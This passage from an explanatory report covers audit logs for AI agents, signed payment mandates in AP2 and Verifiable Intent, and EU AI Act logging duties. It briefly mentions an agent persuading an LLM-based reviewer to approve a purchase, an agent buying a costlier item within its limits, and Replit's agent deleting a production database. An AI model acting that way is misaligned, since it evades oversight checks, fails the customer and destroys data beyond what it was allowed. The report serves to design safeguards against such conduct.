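Many companies won't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain sufficient for internal audits if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. Two companies that agree in advance on a timestamping service may also find that cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. Publishing on a blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust.

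### Signed mandates for purchases

These methods protect a record of an agent's actions, but a shop or bank also needs evidence that the customer authorised those actions. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which records the customer's authorisation in signed documents called mandates. *Agents of Commerce* describes the original version, which had separate mandates for the customer's intent, the basket and the payment.

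The current version of AP2, 0.2, has two kinds of mandate. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment. If the customer won't be present for the purchase, she signs both in an "open" form that contains limits instead of a finished basket. When the agent has found something to buy, it signs "closed" versions for that exact basket.

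Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy a certain pair of running shoes for up to $120. The agent drafts the open mandates, and a trusted screen shows them to her. The protocol requires this screen to run on ordinary code, not a language model, so that the agent can't change what she sees. She approves with her fingerprint and leaves. The agent later finds the shoes for $119 plus $10 delivery, a total of $129.

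| Document | Signed by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Customer | One pair of these shoes, from either of two shops |
| Open Payment Mandate | Customer | No more than 12,000 cents |
| Basket | Shop | The shoes and delivery, 12,900 cents |
| Closed mandates | Agent | Buy this basket and pay 12,900 cents |

The shop checks the basket against the open Checkout Mandate and finds nothing wrong, because the item and the shop are both allowed. The price limit is in the Payment Mandate, which is checked by the credential provider, the company that supplies the agent with a means to pay, such as a card token. The provider finds that 12,900 is over the 12,000 limit, refuses to release the token, and returns a signed receipt with an error.

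The agent can then look for a cheaper offer or ask the customer to approve the $129 basket herself. It can't change the limit without invalidating her signature. The checks must also run in ordinary code, because the agent might persuade an action reviewer that reads its messages to approve the purchase.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature is strong evidence that the holder of a particular key approved a document and that nobody has changed it since. But the key may not belong to the customer. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also accepts signatures from companies on a list of trusted agent providers. Such a signature shows that the provider vouches for the customer's approval, and an auditor has to decide whether to believe the provider.

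The signature also doesn't prove that the document matches what the customer wanted. She may have meant $120 for the shoes alone and been happy to pay extra for delivery. The specification leaves open how the agent turns her words into limits. If she had asked only for "running shoes", the agent could have listed a dozen models, and she might have approved the list without reading it. Signing Maya's instruction "cancel my job" would not have made it any less ambiguous.

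A poor choice can also satisfy every limit. If one of the two allowed shops sells the shoes for $118 and the other for $95, the agent can buy the more expensive pair and still pass every check. The mandates prove that she authorised a purchase at that price, but not that the agent served her well.

In a dispute, an auditor can confirm that the mandates, basket and receipts belong together by recomputing the digests that link them. But AP2 doesn't specify how to resolve the dispute or how long anyone must keep the evidence.

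### Verifiable Intent and actual use

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to give customers, shops and card issuers the same tamper-resistant record of what a customer authorised. It is compatible with AP2 and can work with other protocols. Legal Context Protocol, a website that summarises the design, describes three layers. The card issuer signs the first, which ties the customer's identity to a card and lasts about a year. The customer signs the second, which sets the limits on what the agent may do.

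The issuer's signature helps show whose key approved a purchase by linking the authorisation to a cardholder the bank knows, but it can't clarify a vague instruction.

Both specifications are at an early stage. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* is a version 0.1 draft. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, whose working groups will develop it further. AP2's documentation includes code samples, and Mastercard promised to build Verifiable Intent into its Agent Pay service in the months after the announcement, but neither shows how well the mandates work in real purchases or disputes. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* questions whether one company's framework can become the standard for the whole industry.

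### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, but this requirement would not normally cover a shopping agent.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, who develops the system | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
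| 26 | Deployer, who uses the system | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the retention period. Six months may be too short for someone who discovers the harm late. If a refused applicant complains after eight months, the lender may already have lawfully deleted the log.

The Digital Omnibus postponed all three articles until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

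The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system after its release. Article 12 doesn't list the exact fields to record for most systems, but it is more specific about remote biometric identification. For that use, *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, lists the start and end of each use, the database searched, the data that matched, and the people who verified the result.

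Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 also doesn't require hash chains or signatures. A provider could therefore comply with a log that its own staff can edit. FINOS objects that logs only the operator can vouch for formally meet the duty but weaken its purpose, and recommends records an outsider can verify.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, goes further than the Act. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make auditability one of ten principles. Developers should log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and let users inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers should protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever coordinates them should keep their records consistent. The report is non-binding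 guidance.

Bengio and colleagues write that regulators are converging on tamper-evident logs, but the passage of Article 12 that they quote requires only automatic recording. They also advise logging an agent's reasoning, which Agent Flight Recorder leaves out because of privacy, intellectual property and possible contractual bans. OpenAI's investigators relied on such reasoning to explain the attack on Hugging Face. Some companies can't log it because their model's provider hides it from them.

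### The privacy cost of full records

A complete record of an agent's work can contain customers' messages, medical details, passwords and everything the agent read. This makes the log a target for attackers. The log can also conflict with the GDPR's principle that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't offer a tested way to resolve it.

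Agent Flight Recorder keeps the content of each event encrypted and separate from the hash chain. If an auditor needs three events out of a thousand, the company can hand over three keys and keep the rest secret. But the software derives these keys from one key for the whole group of events, so anyone who obtains the group key, for example through a court order, can read every event in the group.

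The same design makes deletion difficult. If a customer asks the company to erase her data, destroying the key to one event isn't enough, because the company can derive that key again from the group key, and the group key from a master secret. Even without the keys, the time of the event and the name of the tool remain readable. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR.

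AP2 limits what each party sees. The Payment Mandate contains only a digest of the basket, so the bank can approve the payment without learning what the customer bought. The bank could otherwise identify the items by hashing every likely basket until one matched the digest, so AP2 requires the shop to use a type of signature that includes a random element. Guessing the items is then not enough to reproduce the digest.

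Companies can also record less. FINOS describes four levels of record-keeping, from almost no retained data to a full, tamper-evident trail that includes the agent's reasoning. It recommends the full trail for high-risk financial transactions and fully autonomous systems. For low-stakes work under human supervision, such as software development with code review, it accepts keeping only basic security logs if a data leak would be worse than a missing record. This is reasonable when colleagues read the code before anyone uses it. But a coding agent with access to live systems needs a fuller record, because it can do damage that no code review would catch, as Replit's agent did when it deleted a production database.
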